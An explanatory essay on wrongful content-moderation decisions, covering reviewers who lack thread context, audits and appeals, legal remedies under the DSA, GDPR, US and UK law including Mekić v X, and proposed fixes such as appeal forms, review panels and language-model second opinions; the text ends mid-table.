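A contractor that rewarded only speed would get careless work, so platforms also set accuracy targets and audit a sample of each reviewer's decisions. These audits catch careless reading but, like Meta's precision figures, can miss context loss when the auditor sees the same reduced view as the reviewer.

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 removed replies. All the numbers are invented, and the auditor makes no mistakes with the evidence available.

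| Removed replies | Number | Verdict if the auditor sees only the reply | Verdict if the auditor sees the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 700 | Correct | Correct |
| Permitted, as the words alone show | 60 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Permitted, as only the thread shows | 240 | Correct | Wrong |
| **Measured accuracy** | | **94%** | **70%** |

The audit of the reply alone misses four-fifths of the mistakes and could penalise a better reviewer. If she finds the threads and leaves all 240 permitted replies up, the auditor will record 240 missed violations. A colleague who never opens a thread will score higher and perhaps get a bonus.

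In a theoretical paper, *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Meta researchers Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) acknowledge that the people who measure a moderation system's accuracy share a rulebook, training and tools with that system, so they can miss errors in what they share. They propose using successful appeals as a separate check. If a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on the original evidence, it has conceded that at least 4.7% were wrong. If it had promised an error rate below 3%, it would have missed that target unless more than about 36% of the reversals were not real admissions of error.

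The check doesn't require appellants to be typical users. If few people appeal, the platform will find fewer errors, but the ones it finds still count.

But context loss can escape this check as well. Agarwal and colleagues count a reversal only if the second reviewer had the same evidence and context as the first. If the second reviewer also sees the cracker reply alone, she will probably uphold the removal. If she sees the photograph, she will restore the reply, but the removal won't count as an error because she had new evidence. Excluding such reversals makes sense when a user sends a doctor's letter that the platform never had, but less sense when the platform had stored the photograph and failed to show it. A platform could count reversals of the second kind separately to get a minimum figure for the mistakes its own tool caused.

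### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the person takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A jammed valve let cooling water drain away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators relied on misleading readings, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed "human error". Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming "human error" leaves out the people who designed the control room and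 the managers who had ignored problems with the filters.

She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s. It sometimes delivered a dose while its display indicated that it hadn't, so technicians repeated the treatment and gave patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already placed the fault there. The technicians also had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain.

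A reviewer whose broken tool showed a reply as a complete post would have been in much the same position as those technicians. If the tool had shown a gap above the reply, she would have been closer to the operators at Three Mile Island, who knew something was wrong but not what.

The concept fits some of the press coverage of October 2024. TechCrunch's *Instagram blames some moderation issues on human reviewers, not AI* mentions the reviewers in its headline but not the tool. Lorikeet sells AI, and its *Instagram owns up to outsized human error in content moderation* goes further, presenting the episode as "highlighting the reliability and predictability of AI". Mosseri's statement doesn't support that, because the failure was in software.

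Other outlets were fairer to the reviewers. Tech.co reported in its headline that the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, had admitted failures, and PhoneArena's *Threads acknowledges "mistakes" in content moderation, makes changes towards improvement* reported that one of the company's tools had broken. Mosseri said "That's on us" about the tool.

The October 2024 failure is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because he accepted the company's responsibility for the tool within days. No individual reviewer was publicly blamed, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were. It is unknown whether the wrongful removals counted against reviewers' accuracy scores. If they did, reviewers may have been penalized for a fault that Meta had publicly accepted as its own.

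### Why software cannot be the one responsible

Software can cause a wrongful penalty without anyone making a bad judgment. A bug at Discord, for example, kept accounts closed after staff had cleared them. Knowing that the fault lies in the code is also useful to engineers.

But of the four tests, software can meet only cause. A classifier does not know that half the conversation is missing. It keeps scoring incomplete threads until someone programs it to stop, and it makes no money from the work. It also can't apologise or compensate anyone. Elish argues that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines can't answer to society in the same way. She adds that "human error" usually means an operator's mistake, when it could equally mean a designer's.

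Elish draws on an article from 1996 in which Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems. All of them can arise in content moderation:

- **Many hands.** Engineers, rule-writers, contractors and reviewers each contribute a little, so each can point to the others.
- **Bugs.** People treat faults as a normal hazard of software and stop asking who should have caught them.
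- **Blaming the computer.** A company announces a "technical error", and the explanation ends there.
- **Ownership without liability.** A company owns the software and profits from it but doesn't accept the cost of its failures.

Meta was probably telling the truth when it attributed the violation notices sent to Facebook groups to a technical error, but someone had still decided how much to test the system and whether a person should check notices before they went out. In the No Kings case, Meta had also chosen what counted as bot activity and what the penalty would be. People are responsible for these choices and can explain and change them.

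### The argument from scale

A platform can defend itself by pointing out that it makes so many decisions that some will be wrong whatever it does. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that the useful questions are therefore which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. She developed the argument in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She regards moderation as mass administration and thinks regulators go wrong when they treat it as a series of small court cases. In her view, giving each user more notices and appeals then produces "accountability theatre", because the decisions that matter most come before anyone reviews a post.

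An invented example shows the appeal of this view. A platform removes ten million posts a year, 5% of them wrongly. For the same money, it can either improve its review tool and cut the error rate to 4%, or hold careful rehearings that restore 30,000 posts. The better tool prevents 100,000 wrongful removals, so it helps far more people.

Appeals also represent some interests better than others. In an interview on *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022), Douek cited an Oversight Board report in which 20 times as many people appealed the removal of their own content as appealed a decision to leave someone else's up. She saw no reason to think Facebook was 20 times worse at removals. A system built around appeals will therefore tend to neglect people harmed by others' posts.

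Douek's argument is a good defence of a reviewer who makes an occasional mistake, and of a platform that can show its error rate is reasonable, but a poor defence of a broken review tool. Nobody can judge sarcasm correctly every time, but a company can check whether its tool displays the parent post. Douek herself directs attention to these earlier design decisions, which the platform makes. A company that relies on her argument also needs error rates that include mistakes caused by missing context, and it cannot get those from an audit that looks only at the reply.

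Even an accurate and impressive rate does not help a user whose post was wrongly removed. If the platform in the example improves its tool, 400,000 users still lose posts wrongly. Balkin (2023) observes that the systems companies built to handle enormous traffic do not treat speech as a matter of rights. A user who believes she had a right to post will not accept the company's overall rate as an answer to her complaint.

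Douek doubts that more process would help her. In an interview with Hendrix, Douek said there was no evidence that giving users more information and time would produce more accurate decisions, and asked whether anyone still needs a ruling on a Facebook post after six months. Perhaps nobody needs one that late for a joke about a cracker, but a correct decision would have been worth a great deal to the father in San Francisco, even ten months after Google closed his account. The case for individual review is therefore much stronger for closed accounts than for most single posts.

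Kate Klonick (2023) argues in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that individual decisions are essential parts of the system Douek wants to improve, and that setting the two against each other endangers protections users have only recently won. *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint* adds a practical reason to hear individual cases, because people who suffer from a problem have an incentive to report it if someone will rule on their complaint. The Colombian cartoon supports this, since Meta reversed the remaining removals only after one user's case reached the Oversight Board. Douek partly agrees, calling individual errors a possible warning of a wider failure.

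In *Platform Federalism* (2026), Artur Pericles Monteiro questions what the argument from scale can justify. Most businesses could say that they can't get everything right, so the impossibility of perfect moderation doesn't settle how the law should treat platforms or who should get to make the mistakes. Monteiro would give user communities the main say over content rules and leave platforms with limited powers. Communities would know more about their own jokes and quarrels than a contractor on another continent. They would still make mistakes, and Reddit's volunteers already disagree about how much of a user's history they can fairly consider.

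## What the law requires of platforms after a wrongful decision

A platform, a contractor and a reviewer can share the blame for a wrongful removal, but the user's legal claim is nearly always against the platform. The strength of that claim depends on where the user lives. The European Union entitles users to the reasons for the decision, an appeal and an opinion from an outside body. In the United States, most lawsuits over removed posts and closed accounts fail. The United Kingdom requires platforms to run a complaints procedure but leaves compensation mainly to contract law.

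### The Digital Services Act, article by article

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how platforms make and correct their decisions. It is binding, unlike the Oversight Board's principles on closed accounts, but it doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Suppose the man who wrote "The dry old cracker on the left" lives in Lyon, and the reviewer removed his reply without seeing the photograph of the cheese board.

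Article 14 requires the platform to enforce its rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for users' fundamental rights. The platform's terms must also describe how it moderates content, including its use of algorithms and human review, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The man could reasonably argue that it isn't diligent to remove a reply without looking at the post it answers, but the article doesn't list the steps that diligence involves.

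After the removal, Article 17 entitles him to a statement of reasons. It must include the type of restriction, the rule he supposedly broke, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision (quoted in Court of Amsterdam, 2024). He would learn that software had flagged his reply. The platform must also state which facts it took into account, but it doesn't have to mention what it left out, so he might never find out that the reviewer hadn't seen the photograph.

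Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives a user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must make it possible to submit "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated complaints" (reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*) and must handle them diligently. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds for reversing the decision, the platform must reverse it. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't make that decision solely by automated means.

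This rules out an appeal like the one in the Al-Shifa case, which Meta rejected on a classifier score alone, but probably not one in which a second person reads the same seven words and clicks "confirm". Much therefore depends on what the man can put in his complaint. If he can write "I meant the cracker in the photo", the second reviewer has a reason to look for a photo.

A user who loses an appeal to the platform can take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. The user can also go to court at any stage.

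Article 54 of the DSA covers compensation. According to Recital 121, in the text published by the Council of the EU, platforms should be liable under national rules for damage caused by their infringements of the DSA. A wrong decision isn't necessarily an infringement. If the platform sent a complete statement of reasons and a qualified person dealt with the complaint, the man may have no claim under Article 54 unless he can show that the enforcement itself was careless or disproportionate.

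Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, such as Meta's automation overturn rate. It doesn't require an error rate for human reviewers. A person decided to remove the cracker reply, so a platform could leave that mistake out of the rate it publishes.

### What a reviewer has to see

None of these articles specifies what a platform must show its reviewers. Article 23 comes closest. It requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. Before suspending a user, a platform must consider all relevant facts apparent from the information available to it. These include how many illegal items the user posted, what share of the user's posts were illegal, how serious the illegal posts were and, where possible, what the user intended.

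The test in Article 23 refers to information available to the platform, which can be much more than the reviewer sees. The cheese-board photograph was on the platform's servers, so a broken review tool would be a poor excuse for not considering it. But Article 23 requires this assessment only for manifestly illegal content, and many of the posts for which people lose their accounts are lawful and break only the platform's own rules.

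The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, people can often demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the result. In July 2024, Amsterdam's district court held that human intervention requires a person who has the authority to change the decision and who takes all the relevant data into account (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). By that standard, a reviewer's confirmation of a flag might not count as human intervention if the reviewer saw only half the conversation.

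*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), similarly recommends looking at a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. According to *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, this includes whether the reviewer has the means to do the job and whether pressure keeps them from questioning the software. A reviewer with 19 seconds per item and a bonus for speed would do badly on both criteria.

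However, the Amsterdam court was deciding whether software had acted alone, and it did not order anyone to improve what reviewers see. The GDPR rule also applies only to decisions with serious effects. Closing an account that someone needs for work may qualify, but removing one joke about a cracker probably doesn't.

In another case, a court ruled against Meta for limiting the reach of a man's posts, including political ones. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court objected that no human had intervened and that he couldn't contest the restriction. The case would have been harder to decide if a human had reviewed the posts without seeing the thread, because there would have been human intervention, even though it may not have been useful.

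### The Commission's finding on Meta's appeals

On 24 October 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram don't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the reason was that the appeals did not appear to let users provide explanations or supporting evidence.

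If the Commission is right, this defect undermines much of Article 20. A platform must reverse a decision when the complaint contains sufficient grounds, but the man in Lyon can't supply any if the form has no space for them.

Meta already lets people who appeal hate-speech removals state their purpose in posting, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the Commission. Telling Meta that a post was a joke doesn't explain the joke, and stating a purpose doesn't help a parent who wants to attach a doctor's letter.

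Meta disputed the finding. Meta and TikTok, which the Commission accused of a separate breach, said they had already made changes and that the Commission's conclusions misrepresented their compliance (Tar, 2025, *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals*). Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission accuses Meta and TikTok of failing to meet their transparency*.

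The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision on the appeals since then, so the finding remains an allegation that Meta contests. A fine would not restore users' removed posts.

### What the outside dispute bodies decide

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies certified under Article 21, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and is free for users. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's own rules, with reference to human rights. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without deciding who was right.

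Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The default figures in the first three rows below are estimates based on the report's rounded totals.

| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform left up reported content | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
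| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

If default decisions counted as wins on the merits, users would have won 88% of all decisions, but that figure would mostly reflect how often platforms failed to send the content.

The 59% can also mislead, because about four-fifths of the decisions the Centre overturned after a review were decisions to leave harmful content online, not wrongful enforcement. For removed posts, the Centre disagreed with the platform about half the time. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so even this figure is not an error rate for removals in general.

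Appeals Centre Europe has been able to review very few account closures. It received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent the content in fewer than 100. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, or send the text of the user's profile instead. Some also argue that a ban for repeatedly sharing possible violations falls outside Article 21. The Centre rejects this argument.

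Even if platforms cooperated fully, some wrongful closures would go undetected, because the Centre asks for the last item that led to a suspension. The woman in the earlier example lost her account partly because of three misjudged jokes, but the last item would be her genuine insult, so the Centre would probably uphold the closure.

The Centre also excludes disputes about hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material, and accepts only suspensions from the previous six months. It would turn away a European parent in the San Francisco father's position because of the subject of his dispute. If he had waited ten months for a letter from the police, he would also have missed the six-month limit.

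The process can work when a platform cooperates. A TikTok user in Romania disputed a suspension for hate speech in March 2025. TikTok sent the Centre the post in May, the Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok reported carrying out the decision. Decisions took 65 days on average. But the Centre often doesn't learn whether a platform has complied. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 disputes about harmful content, and the Centre knew of only a handful in which the platform had implemented its decision.

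Another body, User Rights, reported finding the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. That is higher than the Centre's 59%, but a fair comparison would require separating reviewed cases from defaults in the User Rights figure too.

### Mekić v X: five days of reduced visibility

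Users can also go to court without first going to a dispute body. Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, did this after X, formerly Twitter, hid his account from many of its users.

On 11 October 2023, Mekić criticized an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material in a post on X. The post linked to a news article and contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post as possible child exploitation and restricted his whole account. His account no longer appeared in searches or as a suggestion when people typed his name, and users who didn't follow him did not see his posts in their timelines. Hidden restrictions like this are often called shadowbans.

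X lifted the restriction on 16 October, after a further review found that the post broke no rule. It did not notify Mekić of the restriction or its removal. He found out from other users, wrote to X and received an automatic reply.

The software had misread Mekić's post. Anyone who read it to the end could see that he was discussing a proposed law, so correcting the mistake did not require the surrounding conversation. The lack of notice made it harder for him to ask for a correction.

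He brought two cases, which the Amsterdam district court decided on 4 and 5 July 2024.

| Law | What the court found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | X failed to deliver the full service he paid for | X owes him $1.87 |
| DSA, Article 17 | X did not give adequate reasons for the restriction | No declaration or further order |
| DSA, Article 12 | X lacked an effective contact point for users | X must provide one to him or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000 |
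| Data protection | X's software decided alone, and X explained the decision too late and too vaguely | X must disclose his data or pay €4,000 a day |

X cited contract terms that let it withdraw paid services at any time and for any reason. The court found these terms unfair to consumers and refused to apply them. It accepted that fighting child abuse material is important enough to justify intervention, but this post contained none. The $1.87 was his subscription fee for the days of the restriction.

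X argued that Article 17 didn't apply because it had restricted an account rather than a particular post. The Court of Amsterdam replied that hiding an account also hides its posts. X also cited the size of its platform, but the court answered that the DSA places heavier obligations on large platforms. The court still refused to declare that X had acted unlawfully, because by then Mekić knew the reasons for the restriction and had not claimed any harm from the breach.

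Leerssen (2024) writes in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* that, to his knowledge, the ruling is the first award of damages under the DSA. But the court based the award on the contract, so someone with a free account, who has no subscription fee to recover, would have to prove another kind of loss.

In the data protection case, X argued that people were involved because they had set the detection system's parameters. The Rechtbank Amsterdam rejected this because no person took part in the decision to restrict Mekić. The court considered the effects significant because he used the account professionally and because a suspected link to child abuse could have led to a report to NCMEC. X denied making such a report, and the court found insufficient evidence that it had.

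The court objected to X's failure to notify Mekić promptly, but not to X restricting his account while it investigated. Prompt notice would have given him a chance to contest the restriction. A platform can therefore act quickly on a worrying flag, as long as it promptly tells the user and lets a person correct any mistake.

### The appeal over X's internal notes

Pinsent Masons reports that X sent Mekić some information in August 2024, but the two sides disagreed about whether it was enough. They argued mainly about Guano, an internal system that records every action X takes on an account. X released the Guano notes but blacked out large parts as trade secrets.

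On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in Mekić's favour. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the unredacted notes and checked each section. X couldn't explain why showing Mekić the labels on his own account would help people evade its systems. The court let X withhold its employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, since those times might help people who run bots.

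MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data or face daily* (2026) says that X suspended Mekić, though X had only made his account harder to find. It also reports that he had received about 10% of his data. The Dutch state secretary for justice confirmed in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet* (van Bruggen, 2026) that the ruling took effect immediately. She considered it an application of existing law rather than a new interpretation, but one that other users can learn from.

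The appeal concerned only his data. He had brought the contract claim under the European small claims procedure, and X complained during the case that the procedure allows no appeal.

A log like Guano could be more useful to a wrongly banned user than $1.87. If it distinguishes automated actions from human ones, it could show whether a person ever reviewed the account. But Mekić waited two and a half years for this ruling on a five-day restriction, and someone who has lost a business account can't wait that long.

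Users can complain to their national authority under the DSA, and Mekić complained to the Dutch one, the ACM, within days. The ACM refused to take action in March 2025 (*Afwijzing verzoek tot handhaving tegen X*). Van Bruggen explained that the ACM sets priorities by weighing the harm, the public interest and its ability to act effectively, and that it may consider a pending lawsuit.

### The United States: few claims survive

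An American in Mekić's position would probably have lost. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have often applied this to removals too, because deciding what to take down is part of a publisher's work. Another part of the law protects platforms that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material.

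The First Amendment does not help the user either, because it limits the government, not private companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that choosing which posts to include in a feed can be protected expression by the platform, so a law that forced Meta to restore posts could violate Meta's First Amendment rights.

Section 230 doesn't block every contract claim, and a platform that breaks a specific promise to a user may be liable. But terms of service usually reserve a broad right to remove posts and close accounts, so users have trouble finding a promise that the platform broke. Mekić won because the Amsterdam court refused to apply terms of this kind.

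Another federal statute would have made it harder for the two fathers whom Google reported to sue. It limits lawsuits against companies over their reports of suspected child abuse material, with exceptions for misconduct such as actual malice. A reviewer's honest mistake about a medical photograph would be unlikely to qualify.

Without this legal protection, every spammer and harasser could take a removal to trial, and platforms might stop removing abuse to save legal costs. Small platforms would suffer most. Courts would also have to decide which lawful speech a private website must carry. But the same protection covers a platform that ignores a police report clearing the user, and it gives the platform little legal reason to fix a review tool that hides such evidence from reviewers.

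### The United Kingdom: a duty to hear complaints

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to run a complaints procedure that is transparent and easy to use, including by children. Users can complain if a platform removes their post, warns them or bans them because it considers the post illegal. The platform must then take appropriate action.

This basic duty might not cover a complaint from the man with the cracker if the platform removed his reply under its own rule on hate speech, without treating it as illegal. The Act places further duties on the largest services, including a duty to use systems designed to ensure that they remove posts and ban users only in accordance with their terms.

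Ofcom enforces these duties and can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It examines whether a platform's systems comply and doesn't decide individual users' complaints, so users have to seek compensation elsewhere. The Act requires platforms to say in their terms that users can sue for breach of contract if the platform removes their content or bans them in violation of those terms.

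Unlike the DSA, the Act has no rule against deciding complaints solely by automated means. It also doesn't specify what a reviewer must see. A British user could argue that reviewing an appeal without seeing the conversation isn't "appropriate action", much as the man in Lyon could argue that it isn't diligent.

### Why the contractor and the reviewer rarely answer to the user

The DSA and the Online Safety Act both place duties on the provider of the service. If Meta pays another company to review posts in Lyon or London, Meta still owes the user a proper complaints procedure, and regulators would pursue Meta if it failed to provide one. In the United States, the platform is also the obvious defendant, but it can usually defeat a user's claim.

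The contractor has no contract with the user, who probably doesn't know its name. It answers to the platform under their agreement, and the reviewer answers to the contractor that employs her. The user would find it difficult to sue her personally in any of the three systems, and she could rarely restore the post or pay for a lost business.

Data protection law can occasionally make directors and managers personally liable. Van Bruggen told the Dutch parliament that the GDPR doesn't exclude claims against directors personally, and that a regulator can fine a manager who is responsible for a violation. In Mekić's case, however, the court's orders were against X.

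These rules put the legal duty on the company that can repair the tool, but they don't prevent it from passing the cost down to contractors and reviewers. If a regulator fined Meta over wrongful removals, Meta could reduce a contractor's fee for missing its accuracy target, and the contractor could withhold the bonus of the reviewer who saw only seven words.

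## Ways to give reviewers context, and what they cost

The law rarely specifies what a reviewer must see, so platforms largely decide how to supply missing context. They can change which cases go to human reviewers, show those reviewers more context, or let users explain themselves on appeal. Researchers and platforms have tried some of these remedies on real users, but the others are supported only by simulations or by reasoning about how review works.

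### Explanations on appeal

Meta's option to explain a post on appeal grew out of a case about a meme. In a comment, a Facebook user in the United States adapted a cartoon about choosing between two buttons, replacing the character's face with a Turkish flag. The two choices were "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". The joke is that nobody can consistently believe both, but a reviewer who doesn't know the format sees only denial and approval of a genocide. Meta removed the comment as hate speech. A majority of the Oversight Board found that the meme condemned hatred or raised awareness of it, which the rules allowed.

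Meta began letting users add context to their appeals on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November, according to its *Adding Context to User Appeals*. Users can do this whichever rule Meta applied. Meta received more than seven million hate speech appeals in February 2024, and about 5.6 million included an explanation, based on the rounded shares in the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta*. Roughly 1.9 million of these users chose "it was a joke", and 1.1 million said they wanted to raise awareness.

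These numbers show that users want to explain themselves, but not whether explaining helps. The Oversight Board repeats them in its paper on AI and automation without giving an overturn rate. Comparing overturn rates before and after the launch wouldn't settle the question either, because Meta revised its hate speech policy in January 2025 over concerns that it was removing too much (Meta, 2025). A cleaner test would show users' explanations to a random half of the reviewers and compare the two groups' decisions. Every user whose explanation was withheld would then get a second review that included it.

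Reviewers must also be able to act on a user's explanation. In 2021 the Board asked for moderators to have access to local teams and enough time to consult them about satire, according to htxt's *Facebook will highlight a satire provision in its terms of service* (2021). Meta promised to give its regional and escalations teams a framework for judging satire, and was still assessing how to apply it at scale (Meta's *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide*). If ordinary reviewers can't use that framework, explaining that a post was a joke will do little to help the user.

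Users can also lie. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 300 of 1,000 appealed posts were permitted, and that 90% of the users who wrote them say they were joking, as do 40% of the users who broke the rule. A post whose user claims to have been joking then has a 49% chance of being permitted, compared with 30% for all appealed posts. If rule-breakers learn that the claim helps and 90% of them make it, the chance falls back to 30%, and the claim no longer helps the reviewer tell the two groups apart. An explanation the reviewer can check stays useful for longer. For example, the reviewer can reject "I meant the cracker in the photo" if the post has no photo.

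### A randomised trial on Reddit

*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on appeals in r/pics, a photo-sharing subreddit with over 29 million members. Between April and August 2022, 880 banned users appealed. Software assigned 438 at random to Reddit's ordinary process, in which a message goes straight to the moderators. The other 442 received a link to a form. They had to describe their behaviour and its circumstances, explain the rule in their own words, and pick out which of five comments the community would allow. Moderators saw an appeal only after the user had completed the form, which took about five minutes.

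| | Ordinary appeal | Appeal with a form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as share of all appeals | 11% | 10% |
| Granted, as share of appeals seen | 11% | 32% |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |

The overturn rate tripled among the appeals that moderators saw, but the number of people who got back into the community did not increase. The form mainly discouraged users whose appeals would probably have failed. A platform that adds such a form may therefore report a higher overturn rate without having made better decisions.

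The difference between 48 and 42 successes could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out that the form did harm. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points, which would be half of all successes, to a rise of about 2.5. Atreja and colleagues also didn't know who had given up. They suggest that people whose first language isn't English may have found the form harder.

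A moderator interviewed afterwards said the answers supplied context that was hard to find in users' posting histories. It is unclear whether the answers made decisions more accurate, because nobody independently checked which bans were mistakes. The moderators had also told the researchers that they favoured users who accepted responsibility. That makes sense for someone who used a slur, but a woman whose joke the moderator missed has nothing to apologise for and needs a question such as "What did we misunderstand?"

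### The breast cancer picture and better routing

A platform can also correct mistakes by sending reviewers more of the cases that need human judgment. The breast cancer picture that Instagram's classifier wrongly removed supported Pink October, a campaign popular in Brazil. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. Meta restored the picture after the Oversight Board selected the case.

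The Board asked Meta to get better at detecting text on images. In July 2021 Instagram began using such text to recognise pictures about breast cancer. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* credits this change with helping to send 2,500 more items to reviewers in 30 days. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 21 hours a month, which is very little for a company of Meta's size.

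The 2,500 pictures reached a reviewer, but they may not all have stayed up. If reviewers kept 80% of them, 2,000 survived that month because of the change, but if reviewers removed nearly all of them, the change made little difference. Outsiders have to rely on Meta to find out which happened. Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* explains that the company bases such assessments mainly on internal data. In the same case, the Board asked for the share of automated removals that Meta reverses after human review. In its report for the second half of 2024, Meta still listed this as long-term work and planned to share some accuracy data with the Board confidentially.

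Routing images to human review works well for this kind of mistake because the picture contains the evidence. A reviewer who can read "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese doesn't need to see the thread. Someone could print the same words on pornography, but that would only send the image to a human reviewer. Meta also adjusted the nudity classifier to leave up more health-related images without review (Meta (2021)), and the same trick could do more damage there. Neither change would have prevented the mistake with the cheese-board reply, which had already reached a human reviewer.

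### Panels for disputed items

Because one reviewer may be wrong, a platform can ask several to judge the same case. *Venire* presents a tool that does this for selected cases on Reddit. A model trained on a team's past decisions predicts how each moderator would rule on a new comment. The tool recommends a panel if the team is likely to split, or if most of its members would probably disagree with the decision a moderator has just entered. The panel decides by majority, and members can't see how others voted until they have voted themselves.

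The researchers first simulated such panels using about 16,000 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. For each comment, they drew one rating at random as the first decision. If the comment went to a panel, they drew a second rating, and a third if the first two differed. They checked how often the result matched the majority of all five raters. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel worked almost as well as sending all of them. In a harder test, where crowd workers applied a real subreddit's rule against rudeness, the tool had to send about 60%.

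The tool improved consistency most when it picked cases in which the first decision differed from the predicted majority. Picking the most divisive cases barely helped, because when reviewers are almost evenly split, another opinion is about as likely to come from the minority as from the majority.

However, a panel's decisions can be consistent but wrong. More votes help when reviewers weigh the same evidence differently, but not when none of them can see the relevant evidence.

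The prediction model could still be useful if it had access to more context than the reviewer did. In the rudeness test, it also read the beginning of the parent comment. If a platform's software can load a conversation that the review tool fails to display, a sudden run of disagreements between the model and reviewers might reveal the fault. The researchers didn't test this use.

Six Reddit moderators tried the tool on real comments in a mock queue. All of them started panels when they were unsure. Four also decided against a panel because the model's output matched their own judgment, which would be false reassurance if neither was based on the thread. In earlier interviews, moderators worried about extra work and delay. One said that if an answer takes three days, "the post is gone". The tool has not been tried in a live community, so its effect on real removals is unknown.

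### Second opinions and summaries from language models

A language model could read a long thread much faster than a reviewer, then produce its own assessment or a summary. Meta tested more advanced AI systems for enforcement in 2025 and reported in 2026 that it was starting to deploy them.

In *Power Echoes* (2026), carefully written suggestions reduced most of people's biases. But in Yue and Vance's tests the same year, Claude Haiku 5.5 made worse errors on deep replies when it saw the parent comment. A good second opinion may therefore help a reviewer, but a platform can't assume that a model will provide one. Neither experiment had a model check removals by professional reviewers.

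The value of a model's second opinion depends on how much of the conversation the model is given. In the invented queue of 17,900 flagged posts, reviewers who can't see the conversation remove 7,600 violations and 2,970 innocent posts. Suppose a model is given the full threads and gives a different verdict on 60% of the wrongful removals and 10% of the correct ones. A second reviewer then has 2,542 removals to check, of which 1,782 are mistakes. If the model is given only the replies, it may repeat the first reviewers' errors and give a different verdict on just 15% of the wrongful removals, catching about 450 mistakes.

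Reviewers should probably record a decision before they see the model's answer. Two of the moderators who tried *Venire* did this of their own accord to avoid bias.

A summary can leave out the one line that matters. "Two siblings argue and one threatens to kill the other" is a fair summary of the birthday-cake thread, but it makes the joke look worse than the reply did alone. A platform could reduce this risk by showing the parent comment in full and summarising only the rest, with links to the originals. It could test this by randomly giving reviewers the reply alone, the summary or the full thread, and comparing their errors and speed. *Venire* mentions language model summaries only as a future way to review a team's past disagreements.

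### When the context is missing

The table below lists proposed safeguards against failures like the one on Threads and Instagram in October 2024. Each has a partial precedent, but neither *AppealMod* nor *Venire* tested any of them as a fix for a broken review tool.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Main weakness |
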